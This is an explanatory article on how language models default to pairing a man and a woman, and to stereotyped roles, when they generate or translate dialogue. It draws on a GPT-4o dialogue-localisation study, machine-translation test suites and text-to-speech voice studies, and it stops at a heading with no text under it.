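# Default male-female gender roles in dialogue generated by language models

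## What it means for a generated dialogue to have default genders

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. When a user requests a conversation between two people without specifying their genders, the model tends to make one a man and the other a woman. It may also give them familiar roles, such as a man who knows the answers and a woman who asks the questions. Both tendencies are defaults because they appear without the user asking for them.

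In *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting*, Vasselli, Kardinata and colleagues (2025) came across the man-and-woman default while adapting everyday English conversations for Italian, German and Chinese speakers. This task, called localisation, changes names, places and manners as well as the language, so a bar famous for its margaritas may become one famous for its Negroni. Their system usually labelled the speakers "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", but many languages change the form of words to match the gender of the person they describe, so a translation often has to specify gender. They therefore prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer each speaker's gender or make one up. In their initial test, every conversation had one man and one woman, and 88% still did after they rewrote the prompt to ask for other combinations.

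### How a model writes a dialogue, and who uses the result

A language model writes dialogue like any other text, one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the prompt and the text so far. Once it has labeled the opening line with the name "Marco", the rest of the dialogue has to suit a man called Marco.

Training determines which continuations the model treats as likely. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of existing text. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, then adjust it with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. This teaches the model to follow instructions and to answer in ways people prefer.

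Developers also use post-training to discourage offensive output, but it works best on faults visible in a single answer, and an imbalance across many answers is harder to catch. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes a chatbot named Sparrow, gives the example of a model that obeys a rule against stereotypes and never calls women bad scientists, but rarely mentions women when asked about notable scientists. The paper also reports that reinforcement learning can amplify such bias.

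Vasselli and colleagues built their dialogue generator to supply training data for chatbots in languages where real conversations are scarce, so a chatbot can learn from examples that contain another model's habits. They also suggest using it for language lessons, since it can produce the same exchange in simple or formal wording. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are increasingly used to write scripts, stories and other media.

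Language models also generate dialogue for podcasts. *AI-generated podcasts* (Rettberg, 2025) reports that one company, Inception Point AI, was producing 3,000 episodes a week at about a dollar each. The script prompt in *MoonCast* (2025), a podcast generator, asks for a dialogue between two speakers and keeps their names out of the opening, so the listener may learn nothing about them, including their genders, until a voice reads the lines. *GenPod* (2024) describes a news podcast system that alternates a male and a female voice.

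### Who talks to whom, and who does what

The pairing default is the tendency to choose one man and one woman when the speakers' genders are unspecified. The role default is the tendency to give male and female speakers different parts based on stereotypes. A conversation about money can show both defaults, either one alone, or neither.

| | Stereotyped parts | Unstereotyped parts |
|---|---|---|
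| Mixed pair | A man explains mortgages to a woman, who asks simple questions | A man and a woman compare two mortgage offers, and each spots something the other missed |
| Same-gender pair | Two women discuss which dress to spend a bonus on | Two women compare two mortgage offers |

A default is visible only in how conversations are distributed across the cells in a whole corpus (a large collection of texts). A single conversation in the top left cell doesn't show that the model has one. A pairing default concentrates conversations in the top row and a role default concentrates them in the left column, and a corpus can have either default without the other.

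The podcasts that Google's NotebookLM makes from a user's documents usually pair a female and a male voice. In *Modeling turn-taking with distant viewing*, Arnold, Ballier and Saloev (2026) counted the speaker changes in 51 of them. They found 5,991 changes between a female and a male voice and 23 between two voices of the same gender. Some of those 23 are probably errors, because in seven podcasts the software detected a male speaker who was not there. The hosts do not seem to have fixed roles, however. Rettberg found that they switch fairly randomly between explaining and asking, and that across 20 podcasts they spoke for almost exactly the same time. Because NotebookLM uses the same two voices in every episode, these podcasts are poor evidence of which genders a model picks when it is free to choose, but they do show that a male-female pair need not have stereotyped roles.

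Language models can also write stereotyped parts for women and men when the prompt sets the speakers' genders, which leaves no room for a default pairing. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024) prompted models for two lines of dialogue between a woman and a man, a man and a woman, two women or two men, with 100 dialogues for each arrangement in each of six languages. They then used language models to sort the dialogues by topic. With GPT-4 in English, complaints and conflicts made up 39% of the dialogues in which a woman spoke first to a man, 7% of those in which a man spoke first to a woman, and none of those between two women.

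An older and more anecdotal case comes from *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (2022), in which theatre and film professionals drafted scripts with a model. Two of them complained that both protagonists were men and all the supporting characters were women. Although the two leads were the same gender, the split between leading and supporting parts followed traditional gender roles.

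The figures from Zhao and colleagues also give people who care only about which parts women and men get a reason to care about how speakers are paired. In English, careers and personal development were the topic of 43% of the dialogues between two women and 58% of those between two men, but only 7% and 11% of the mixed ones. The exact numbers may not carry over to newer models or longer conversations, since GPT-4 is an old model and the dialogues were only two lines long. If the pattern does, a corpus of mixed pairs will show women talking about their work far less often than a corpus that includes some female pairs.

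### Why harmless dialogues can add up to a harm

The harm that default gender roles might do is usually called representational harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) defines this as representing or referring to someone in a negative, stereotypical, denigrating or unfair way because of their identity. The paper distinguishes it from allocational harm, the inequitable distribution of resources, opportunities or services. A lending model that unfairly turns down women does allocational harm. A script in which women never understand money doesn't deny anyone a loan, but it may shape what people believe about women.

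Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, describe omission as another type of representational harm, which includes treating a group as if it did not exist. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, list erasure alongside stereotyping and demeaning. Role defaults are a form of stereotyping, while the objection to pairing defaults is mostly that they leave groups out.

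Neither complaint applies to a single male-female dialogue. Rauh and colleagues distinguish harm that one output does by itself, such as a slur, from harm that exists only in aggregate. Their example is the sentence "he was a doctor", which is unobjectionable unless the model makes doctors male more often than any other gender. *Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single invented character can be an error, because the character has no true gender for the model to get wrong, but that a pattern of absence over many characters can matter.

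A corpus made up almost entirely of male-female dialogues has few conversations between sisters, between mothers and daughters, or between female friends or colleagues. Men rarely talk to men, and couples are almost always a man and a woman. Someone learning Italian from the corpus would also rarely see a phrase like *siamo stanche* ("we are tired"), which only a group of women uses, because a man and a woman together say *siamo stanchi*, with a masculine ending.

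Non-binary people, who are not exclusively men or women, hardly appear. For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 short texts from five 2023 models, using prompts that didn't specify the characters' identities. Characters with non-binary pronouns made up less than 0.5% for every model except ChatGPT 3.5, which reached 3.9% in classroom stories. Under 3% of the stories about romantic partners showed a couple other than a man and a woman. Those models are long out of date, and the prompts asked for stories rather than dialogue, but the absences are of the same kind.

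It is much less certain how much harm such a pattern does than whether it exists. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this in their own work, which measures how far a set of outputs lies from a chosen standard but does not measure harm.

### The objection from equal numbers

The pairing default can be defended as fair because every mixed pair contains one man and one woman, so a corpus of mixed pairs represents the two equally. Models don't always achieve this balance when they cast a single character. In the 23,800 animal stories of *Neutrality Bites* (2026), 9,673 had a masculine animal and 513 a feminine one.

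Counting speakers by gender gives correct totals but leaves out who talks to whom. A hundred dialogues that each pair a woman with a man contain a hundred women and a hundred men, but no conversations between two women or two men. If a coin toss decided each speaker's gender instead, the totals would be about the same, but roughly 25 of the dialogues would be between two women and another 25 between two men.

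In 1985 the cartoonist Alison Bechdel published a test for films. Its rules, as listed in *Using Data Science to Understand the Film Industry's Gender Gap* (2019), include that the women must talk to each other about something besides a man. *Gender Asymmetries in Reality and Fiction* (2014), which extracts conversation networks from film scripts, includes a film that would fail because its five female characters never speak to each other. Any two-person dialogue that includes a man also fails, even if men and women appear equally often across the whole set of dialogues.

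Equal totals of men and women don't show which roles each gender plays. In dialogues with a hundred women and a hundred men, all the women could be the ones asking simple questions about mortgages. Zheng and colleagues point out that, for generated characters in general, the overall shares can match a standard exactly while the content remains stereotyped.

It is harder to decide what the mix of pairs ought to be. Zheng and colleagues prompted each of six models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Whether that is too many depends on the comparison. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and we can't tell from the outputs which figure should apply. Likewise, the coin toss is a convenient reference for pairs, but real conversations need not follow it, and a lesson about married life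 would reasonably contain more mixed pairs than one about a football team.

Still, a corpus of almost nothing but mixed pairs is open to objection even without an exact target. Zheng and colleagues argue that treating a group of a country's residents as incompatible with a role needs a justification. They were writing about single characters, but it seems fair to ask for the same justification when women never speak to women in a corpus. Mixed pairs may sometimes be justified in audio. Rettberg suspects that pitch is the only difference between NotebookLM's two voices, so a mixed pair may help listeners tell the hosts apart. That justification does not apply to a written dialogue with names beside the lines.

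### What coding gender as male or female leaves out

Most research on gender in language technology sorts people only into male and female. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) examined 150 language-processing papers that mention gender. Only 5.6% of those on coreference resolution (working out which words in a text refer to the same person) explicitly included non-binary identities, and the other papers were similar. *Beyond the binary* (2024) reviewed 107 papers on speech technology and found that 86% presented gender as binary and 73.8% never defined the term, though definitions had become more common in the last few years the review covered.

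Researchers often have a practical reason for using only two gender categories. Kazemi and colleagues did so to compare their results with existing labour statistics and studies of film and television. Zhao and colleagues cite the limits of the models and the scope of their project, and acknowledge that gender is wider than their categories. Arnold and colleagues' method produced only two categories because it assigned gender by a threshold of vocal pitch, which they call blunt.

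Prompts that mention only women and men, such as those Zhao and colleagues used, can't show how a model would portray anyone else. Shieh and colleagues could report that non-binary characters were nearly missing only because they had included a non-binary category.

Two categories also leave out characters whose gender the text never states, who are distinct from non-binary characters. In *Neutrality Bites*, 57.2% of the stories either avoided gendering the animal or used a neutral pronoun such as "it", while only two of the 23,800 used "they" for a single character. A coder limited to male and female would have to guess the character's gender in more than half of these stories or discard them. The problem is worse in dialogue, because a pair can't be classified if either speaker's gender is unclear.

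## The dialogue localisation study that reported 88 per cent male-female pairs

The 88% figure comes from a paper by Vasselli and colleagues that was mainly about how to make training conversations in other languages without translating English ones. Translations often keep American settings and brands, and faithful ones also carry over any clumsy phrasing in the original. Earlier researchers had avoided this by giving human writers an outline of each conversation, adapted to their culture, and asking them to write it afresh in their own language. Native speakers preferred the results to direct translations, but paying people to write every conversation is hard on a large scale. Vasselli and colleagues replaced the human writers with a language model, using an outline format that they named Dialogue Act Script.

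### From margaritas to a Negroni

The system adapts a conversation in three steps. In the first, encoding, a model replaces each turn with a label for what the speaker is doing, plus the few details needed to rebuild the line. Each label is one of 15 dialogue acts, such as informing, suggesting or rejecting. In one English conversation, a restaurant employee tells a customer that the place is famous for its Cuervo Gold margaritas, which the model encodes as `inform(subject=restaurant, attribute=famous, object=Cuervo_Gold_margaritas)`.

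The localisation step then changes the object to a Negroni for Italians and leaves the dialogue act unchanged. The last step, decoding, writes a new line from the edited code: *Siamo famosi per il nostro Negroni* ("We are famous for our Negroni"). It works without the English sentence as input, so it can't copy the English phrasing. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate and localise the same conversation with a single prompt, it kept the margaritas.

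The conversations came from *DailyDialog* (2017), a collection of 13,118 everyday dialogues from websites for English learners. Its compilers removed every dialogue with more than two speakers, so each one has a single pair to count. Vasselli and colleagues used 80 of them, eight from each of ten topics such as work, health and tourism. Each dialogue had between 8 and 16 turns. They ran the system with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

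Encoding seems to lose little of what the speakers mean. GPT-4o agreed with two human annotators on the labels almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.82 and 0.77, against 0.84). On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the researchers decoded conversations back into English, annotators rated them 4.63 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning. In the main test, native speakers of Italian, German and Chinese preferred the system's conversations to professional translations by a wide margin for fluency, coherence, cultural relevance and suitability to the situation.

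### Why the model had to choose genders

The first version of the system had no information about who the speakers were, and its conversations often sounded too formal or stiff. The codes recorded what people said but not how politely or casually they said it. Vasselli and colleagues therefore added a step before localisation, in which GPT-4o read the English conversation, summarised the scene and wrote a short biography of each speaker, giving their name, age, gender and relationship to the other speaker. The gender could be M, F or X, which the researchers report as non-binary. They included gender because many languages need it for their grammar.

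The biographies improved the conversations, according to GPT-4o, which the researchers also used as a judge. Against human and machine translations, the Italian conversations won on fluency 73% of the time without biographies and 91% with them. The German conversations won on cultural relevance 72% of the time without biographies and 86% with them. Native Italian speakers reviewed ten conversations and agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts. Leaving out the biographies would have reduced this quality somewhat without avoiding the choice of gender, since some Italian lines would still have needed masculine or feminine endings.

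Grammar does not explain why GPT-4o chose a man and a woman, although it was the reason for asking about gender. The model wrote the biographies from the English text, using a prompt that does not mention a target language. A separate prompt then adapted the finished biographies for Italian, German or Chinese speakers. GPT-4o had therefore defaulted to male-female pairs before any of the three languages was involved, so the study tests that default once, not three times.

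### Before and after the new instruction

After the initial test, in which every pair was a man and a woman, the researchers added the sentence "Don't let every conversation be between a man and a woman" to the biography prompt, followed by a request to vary the combinations. The published prompt also contains an example in which two coworkers chat in an office break room. Alex is a 35-year-old project manager marked M, and Jamie is a 28-year-old software developer marked X.

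The paper reports its results only as percentages. The last two columns of this table show reconstructed counts that could have produced them.

| Speakers | Reported share | Count if there were 80 conversations | Count if there were 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man and a woman | 88% | 70 | 44 |
| Two men | 6% | 5 | 3 |
| Two women | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| A non-binary person and a woman | 4% | 3 | 2 |

The instruction had some effect, but the share of male-female pairs stayed far above the 50 per cent expected if each speaker's gender were chosen at random between male and female. This is possibly because each request contained a single conversation, so GPT-4o had no record of the combinations it had already used. No conversation paired a man with a non-binary person, so the model did not simply copy the example.

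Half of the speakers were men, 48% were women and 2% were non-binary, yet only 2% of conversations were between two women. On a scale where −1 means every pair is mixed and 0 means the two speakers' genders are unrelated, the pairs without a non-binary speaker score about −0.8.

The paper's ethics section gives the 88% figure without the 100% from the initial test, which appears only in an appendix, so readers could easily mistake 88% for GPT-4o's default behaviour.

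Only one character changed gender when GPT-4o adapted the biographies for each language. A non-binary speaker became a man in the German and Italian versions but stayed non-binary in the Chinese version. Since every non-binary speaker had a woman as a partner, this change created one more male-female pair in German and in Italian. If the published percentages describe the biographies before adaptation, as they seem to, the true share in those two languages was slightly above 88%.

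The prompt for adapting the biographies included an instruction for GPT-4o to choose names that suited each speaker's gender, but none to keep that gender unchanged. Many more words change to match a person's gender in German and Italian than in Chinese, which may also have made a non-binary character harder to keep. The researchers don't offer an explanation, and a single character is too little evidence for one.

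### How many conversations the percentages describe

Vasselli and colleagues don't say how many conversations they counted, either in the initial test or after changing the prompt. The natural guess is that they counted all 80. Counts of 70, 5, 2 and 3 would then give 87.5%, 6.25%, 2.5% and 3.75%. These match the published figures only if 87.5 rounds up to 88 and 2.5 rounds down to 2. Some software, including the programming language Python, does this by default because it rounds halves to the nearest even number.

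A sample of 50 conversations would fit exactly, since 44, 3, 1 and 2 are 88%, 6%, 2% and 4% of 50. Some nearby totals, such as 49 and 51, also fit after rounding. The paper lists an online repository for its code and data, and if the biographies are there, counting them would show the sample size.

The main conclusion doesn't depend on which total is right. If the conversations were a random sample, a standard 95% margin of error would put the male-female share between about 79% and 93% for 70 of 80, and between about 76% and 94% for 44 of 50. Both ranges are far above half. The smaller categories are much less certain, because the 2% for pairs of women is based on only one or two conversations. There are too few conversations in these categories to conclude that GPT-4o prefers pairs of men to pairs of women.

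The size of the improvement is uncertain too. If the initial test used only a few conversations, the 100% result could have been partly luck, and the instruction's true effect may be even smaller than the observed drop of 12 percentage points.

### Inferred and invented genders

GPT-4o had to infer the speakers' genders where the conversation gave clues and invent them where it didn't. The 88% figure includes both cases. Some of the English conversations name their speakers, and GPT-4o was instructed to keep any names it found. If a conversation is clearly between Susan and Billy, a male-female pair is a correct reading of the text and not evidence of the model's defaults. The figure would be stronger evidence of a default if it covered only conversations that don't indicate either speaker's gender.

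Some of the source conversations, however, have two speakers of the same gender. Lee, Park and Kim (2022) found such cases when they adapted 2,541 conversations from *DailyDialog* for *DailyTalk*, a collection of speech recorded by two voice actors. They wanted one male and one female speaker in every conversation, so they tried to change one speaker's gender, and dropped the conversation if it then no longer fitted its labels for emotion, topic or dialogue act.

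Lee and colleagues don't report how many conversations they had to change, so we can't tell from their work how many of the 80 should have had two men or two women. It does make the initial result look more suspicious, because if any conversation in that test was clearly between two people of the same gender, GPT-4o must have assigned it a man and a woman despite the text. Their work also shows that people can build an entirely mixed corpus from the same material, though in this case they did it on purpose.

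Vasselli and colleagues could have checked whether GPT-4o produced more male-female pairs than human translators do with the same text, by counting the translators' choices. Professional translators had already produced Italian, German and Chinese versions of the conversations, and they too must sometimes have had to decide whether a speaker was a man or a woman. The researchers compared these translations with their own system's output only for quality.

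### Pairings without an analysis of roles

The ethics section describes the pattern as a tendency to assign "male-female gender roles", but the evidence covers only which genders were paired. The researchers did not report what jobs the men and women had, who gave advice, who asked questions or whether any of this followed stereotypes. The study is therefore evidence that GPT-4o paired men with women by default, but it leaves open whether the model also assigned roles by gender.

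A system like this one could still produce stereotyped roles, mainly through the genders it assigns to speakers. Encoding preserves the roles in the English conversation, so in the Italian restaurant one person still asks about the menu and the other still recommends the house speciality. When neither has a stated gender, GPT-4o determines which of them is the man. If it usually made the person who answers a man and the person who asks a woman, that would be a role default, even though the model had not changed what either speaker does.

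Gender could also affect the wording. The decoding prompt included both speakers' genders, ages and relationship, with an instruction for GPT-4o to use this information when writing the lines. Two customers with the same encoded turns might therefore sound different if one is a woman and the other a man. A researcher could test this by swapping the genders in the biographies, decoding the same codes again and comparing the lines, but the paper reports no such test.

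### One remedy on one model

The researchers say that they attempted "some mitigation strategies", but they describe only the rewritten prompt. They do not report trying a stronger instruction, an example with two women or a fixed combination for each conversation. The study shows that the default persisted after one mild request, but it doesn't show that other requests would also fail.

All the biographies came from GPT-4o, so the study can't show whether models from other companies behave the same way. It also doesn't report whether GPT-4o would assign the same genders if it wrote the biographies again. The researchers set the model to vary its wording only slightly during localisation and decoding, but they don't report a separate setting for the biographies. A setting that allowed more variation might have changed the mix of pairs.

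### No replication on newer models

No known study has repeated the count on the models of 2026. The closest work is *Efficient ASR Training with Conversations that Never Happened* (Gedeon and Mihajlik, 2026), which used five newer models to write Hungarian conversations for training speech recognition software. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3-235B. Before writing a conversation, the model listed each speaker's age, gender, occupation and role in the conversation. Hungarian grammar doesn't require a gender, but the system used the listed gender to pick each speaker's voice.

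Gedeon and Mihajlik tested up to 500 conversations from each model. They measured how much the resulting speech improved the software, but did not report how the genders were paired. Their prompts encouraged varied topics and a realistic range of ages and occupations, but the paper does not mention a similar request for gender. Counting the gender pairings in the two-person conversations among these 2,500 would help test whether the default persists in newer models. It would also avoid one weakness of the original study, because these models invented the conversations instead of working from an English source that already had genders.

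GPT-4o is still used for this kind of work. *TalkFa* (2026), a collection for testing language models in Farsi, includes 6,599 *DailyDialog* conversations, about 80 times as many as Vasselli and colleagues used. GPT-4o translated them with instructions to adapt cultural references for Iranians, and two native speakers then reviewed and revised every one. Farsi has a single word for "he" and "she", so these translations can leave a speaker's gender unspecified more often than Italian ones can, though names may still indicate it. The conversations are labelled for dialogue acts and emotions, but not for the speakers' genders.

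Results from other kinds of writing don't show how models pair genders in dialogue. The six models tested in *Neutrality Bites*, which included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 according to GeekWire (2026), made far more of their animal characters male than female. A model with that tendency might write more conversations between two males, or it might still make the second speaker a woman whenever the first is a man. The researchers looked at one character at a time, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

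## How a model settles the gender of each speaker

A written conversation can leave both speakers' genders open if nothing in it depends on them. "I'm exhausted" and "So am I" would suit any two people. Gender comes in when the model fills in a biography, gives a speaker a first name, calls someone "he" or "she", writes in a language whose word endings vary with gender, or turns the script into speech. Biographies, names and pronouns can stay neutral, but French adjectives often have to be masculine or feminine, and voices rarely sound neutral.

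### Biographies, names and pronouns

The biography form in Dialogue Act Script had no "unknown" option for gender, so GPT-4o had to record every speaker as male, female or non-binary, even when the English conversation gave no clue.

First names are more flexible. A model can choose a name that indicates gender, such as Susan or Billy, or one that women and men share, such as Alex. A neutral name may only postpone the decision, though. If the next step needs a gendered grammatical ending or a voice, Alex must be assigned a gender.

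Two people talking to each other in English rarely need a gendered pronoun, because "I" and "you" don't show gender. Pronouns such as "she" appear in narration, in remarks about a third person and in anything written about the conversation later. English allows "they" for one person, but models don't always choose a neutral word. *Translate With Care* (2025) gives an example from Azerbaijani, which has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". A short text describes a woman called Pauline and a man called Atif, and says that one of them is kind without showing which. The paper reports that Google Translate used "he" for the kind person, while two models that the researchers had trained on such cases used "one".

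A summary can add a gender that the conversation never gave. To catch this, *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025) uses a language model as a judge to check whether a summary presents anyone as male or female without evidence in the transcript.

Readers also assign genders to speakers themselves. For *A Cracked Mirror* (2026), researchers told language models to chat in a more masculine or feminine manner, then asked people how their chat partner came across. Models told to be neither still seemed slightly masculine on average, although individual impressions varied a lot.

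### "I am happy" in French

In French, a happy man says *Je suis heureux* and a happy woman says *Je suis heureuse*, as Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo point out in *WMT24 Test Suite* (2024). A model translating "I am happy" from a dialogue between two unnamed people can use evidence from elsewhere in the conversation, such as a reply that contains the word "madam". If there isn't any, it has to guess or find another wording. *Quel bonheur !* ("What happiness!") doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but it sounds more excited than the original. Writing both endings, as in *heureux/heureuse*, works on a form but not in spoken dialogue.

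How often a model has to choose a speaker's gender depends on the language and the sentence. The German for "I am happy", *Ich bin glücklich*, is the same for everyone. In Spanish, a speaker can use the neutral *Estoy feliz*, the masculine *Estoy contento* or the feminine *Estoy contenta*. *EuroGEST* (2025), a multilingual test of gender stereotypes, asked annotators to mark which first-person sentences reveal the speaker's gender, and told them to expect none in some languages and some but not all in others.

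Polish is one of the more demanding languages because its past-tense verbs show the speaker's gender. "I did it" is *zrobiłem* from a man and *zrobiłam* from a woman, so Polish speakers can hardly describe their day without revealing their gender. *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) warns that a model may copy the user's form or switch genders partway through. It leaves measuring how often this happens in long conversations to a later study.

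When models have to guess a person's gender, they mostly guess masculine. *FairTranslate* (2025) tested translations of English job titles into French, where "nurse" can become *infirmier*, *infirmière* or the inclusive *infirmier.ière*. Models mainly chose the masculine form, except for a few jobs with a strong female stereotype. This tendency alone would produce dialogues between two men, so the default male-female pairing needs further explanation.

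In French, as in Italian, a mixed group takes the masculine plural, so a woman may say *nous sommes heureux* ("we are happy") about herself and her male colleagues. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes Gemini 2.5 treating that phrase as a very strong sign that the speaker was a man. If one model picks a masculine ending by default, another model that reads the dialogue later may record the speaker as male.

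Audio gives a translation model more information, because the speaker's voice may suggest which gendered ending to use. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) found that this doesn't always help. In one type of model, the researchers could often identify the speaker's gender from the model's internal numbers even when the translation got it wrong. Some sentences used a feminine ending on one word and a masculine ending on another for the same woman.

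### How one speaker's gender affects the other's

Dawkins and colleagues provide the closest evidence on whether models choose the second speaker's gender to fit the first. Their test suite accompanied the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation, which compares translation systems every year. It contains short, novel-style English passages in which two characters describe themselves or each other. The systems translated these into Spanish, Czech or Icelandic, where most adjectives have masculine and feminine forms. The researchers looked up each translated adjective in dictionaries to see which gender the system had given the character.

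The passages most relevant to pairing have a narrator known only as "I" and a second character who is clearly a man or a woman. The narrator might say "I think I'm generous", and the other character might reply "No, you're patient". Both adjectives describe the narrator, whose gender is never given. A system that ignored the other character would use feminine endings for the narrator equally often whether that character was a man or a woman.

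The table gives Dawkins and colleagues' results for the four systems they list as most affected in Spanish. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how often the endings would imply a man talking to a woman if half of the other characters were men and half were women.

| System | Narrator feminine when talking to a man | Narrator feminine when talking to a woman | Implied mixed pairs |
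|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 42% | 7% | 67% |
| Command R+ | 76% | 43% | 67% |
| IKUN-C | 29% | 70% | 29% |
| IKUN | 26% | 73% | 27% |

A system with no pairing tendency would score exactly 50% in the last column, however strongly it preferred masculine endings. Claude 3.5 had both tendencies. It made the narrator male more often than not, even in conversations with a man, but it was far more likely to make the narrator a woman when the other character was a man than when it was a woman. IKUN and IKUN-C usually gave the narrator the same gender as the other character.

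A preference for the same gender was more common than one for opposite genders. Of the 16 systems that translated into Spanish, seven shifted by more than 10 percentage points towards the same gender and two towards the opposite gender. For Icelandic, the counts were eight and two out of 14. Czech was the only language where more systems preferred opposite genders, by nine to five out of 20. One commercial system, ONLINE-A, leaned towards same-gender pairs in Spanish and mixed pairs in Czech, so the tendency isn't a fixed property of a system.

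Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Command R+, however, leaned towards pairing a man with a woman in every language they were tested on. These are general-purpose models, the kind that people also use to write dialogue. GPT-4's tendency was slight in Spanish, where it almost always gave the narrator masculine endings, whatever the other speaker's gender. Its tendency was large in Czech, where the narrator was a woman in 50% of cases when the other speaker was a man, but in only 3% when the other speaker was a woman.

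### Why the error starts early and persists

The tendency also causes mistakes when the passage states both genders. The next table shows how often four systems chose the correct Spanish ending.

| System | One gender stated | Both stated, same gender | Both stated, opposite genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 98.7% | 79.7% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95.7% | 80.6% | 97.7% |
| ONLINE-A | 73.4% | 82.8% | 66.8% |
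| ONLINE-G | 72.6% | 82.7% | 62.5% |

Command R+ made almost no mistakes in dialogue between a man and a woman but got about one adjective ending in five wrong between two men or two women. Many of these errors come from the position of the adjective. In one template, a man says "I think you're" followed by an adjective, and only the next sentence, "He laughed back", shows that the listener is also a man. A system that translates from left to right writes the adjective before it translates that sentence. It could still use the rest of the English passage to choose the ending, but the affected systems often seem to rely on the speaker's gender instead, giving the listener either the same gender or the opposite one.

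The listener then replies with an adjective about himself. His gender is clear by now, but Dawkins and colleagues found that if the first adjective was wrong, this one was likely to be wrong too. They suggest the system may be keeping its description of the character consistent. Their statistical analysis supports this more for some systems than for others. An earlier ending had a clear effect on later ones in Llama 3 70B but no significant effect in Command R+. Position mattered in both.

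The template may exaggerate the drop for same-gender pairs. After a man has spoken, "He laughed back" could briefly seem to describe the same man, but "She laughed back" has to describe someone else. This can't explain the whole pattern, because ONLINE-A and ONLINE-G did better with same-gender pairs, and the preference for mixed pairs also appeared when the narrator's gender was never stated.

### Adverbs and job descriptions

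An adverb describing how someone speaks can also affect the choice. Dawkins and colleagues tested sentences such as "I think I'm courageous," followed by "I said", "I said suavely" or "I said gently". The sentences don't indicate the speaker's gender, but the Czech system CUNI-MH used feminine endings in 70% of cases with no adverb, 38% with a stereotypically masculine adverb and 95% with a stereotypically feminine one. In Czech, 14 of the 20 systems shifted by more than 10 percentage points between the two kinds of adverb. In Spanish, only 6 of 16 did, and GPT-4 chose masculine endings nearly every time regardless of the adverb. The test used just three adverbs of each kind, so other adverbs might give larger or smaller shifts.

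Descriptions of the characters had a similar effect. When a passage described people with phrases like "the pretty nurse" and "the strong doctor" without stating their gender, Claude 3.5 used feminine Spanish endings 39% of the time for the stereotypically female characters and never for the stereotypically male ones. For GPT-4, the rates were 27% and 0%.

Some systems sometimes followed the stereotype even when the text stated a character's gender. GPT-4 chose the right Spanish ending 99% of the time when a character's pronoun matched the stereotype, but only 53% of the time when it didn't, as with a secretary referred to as "he". Command R+ fell only from 100% to 95%.

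These results suggest a second way for mixed pairs to arise. Every passage with character descriptions had one stereotypically male character and one stereotypically female one, so a system that followed both stereotypes would produce a man and a woman even if it had no preference for mixed pairs. The same could happen in a generated dialogue whose scene calls for a doctor and a nurse. The model would choose the roles first and then the genders to match, so a stereotype about roles would look like a pairing default in the data. Counting mixed pairs in dialogues between people with the same job would help separate the two causes.

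### What the translation test leaves open

The test suite has an advantage over the localisation study because it holds one speaker's gender fixed and measures the effect on the other. But the systems translated characters that someone else had written, and a model that invents both speakers may behave differently. The passages are also artificial, and the analysis includes only masculine and feminine translations. Dawkins and colleagues did see translations that avoided marking gender, for example by using adjectives with a single form or nouns in place of adjectives, but they left measuring how often this happens to future work.

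All of these systems date from 2024 or earlier. *ConGA* (2026) tested how two translation models handle people whose gender the English text doesn't specify, and both still mostly translated them as masculine. It did not vary the gender of a conversation partner, and no known test has repeated that comparison on 2026 models, so it is uncertain whether the pairing effect persists.

### Speech models and the choice of a voice

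A speech model can avoid indicating a speaker's gender less easily than a translator can, because even a voice of medium pitch gives listeners some impression of gender. A developer can choose the voice in advance, as developers of most podcast generators do, or let the model pick.

*Who Gets the Mic?* (Puhach, Payberah and Székely, 2025) tested Bark, a text-to-speech model from the company Suno that selects a voice if the user doesn't supply one. The researchers gave it 26 short texts in which a speaker names their profession, such as "I work as a developer", and generated ten recordings of each. Software classified the voices as male or female, and the researchers checked the results by listening. They counted a profession as leaning towards one gender if at least 70% of its recordings had a voice of that gender, and they repeated the test to see which leanings persisted.

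Bark used a mixture of voices, or changed its preference between runs, for 19 of the 26 professions (73%). It followed the stereotype for four (15%), giving mechanics male voices and hairdressers, librarians and teachers female ones. It went against the stereotype for three (12%), giving female voices to chief executives, cooks and analysts. Overall, stereotypically male and female jobs were equally likely to get a female voice.

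The text does affect whether Bark produces a male or female voice. When Puhach and colleagues added a line such as "My name is David", 89% of the recordings with a man's name had a male voice and 80% of those with a woman's name had a female one. A few other words also had lasting effects. "Macho" led to male voices, while "prissy" and "fussy", but also "seashell" and "handsome", led to female ones.

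Without such clues, the share of female voices varied with the passage. It was no more than about 30% of recordings for most neutral texts but averaged around 60% for the sentences about professions, so Bark can't be said to have a single default gender. The study covers only English and one speaker at a time, so it can't show whether Bark would choose a second voice to contrast with the first.

A preset voice can override the gender implied by the script. Bark comes with ten English presets, nine male and one female, and in one analysis the preset had about four times as much influence on the final voice as a name in the text. A script about two women could end up with a male speaker because only one preset is female.

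### NotebookLM's fixed pair

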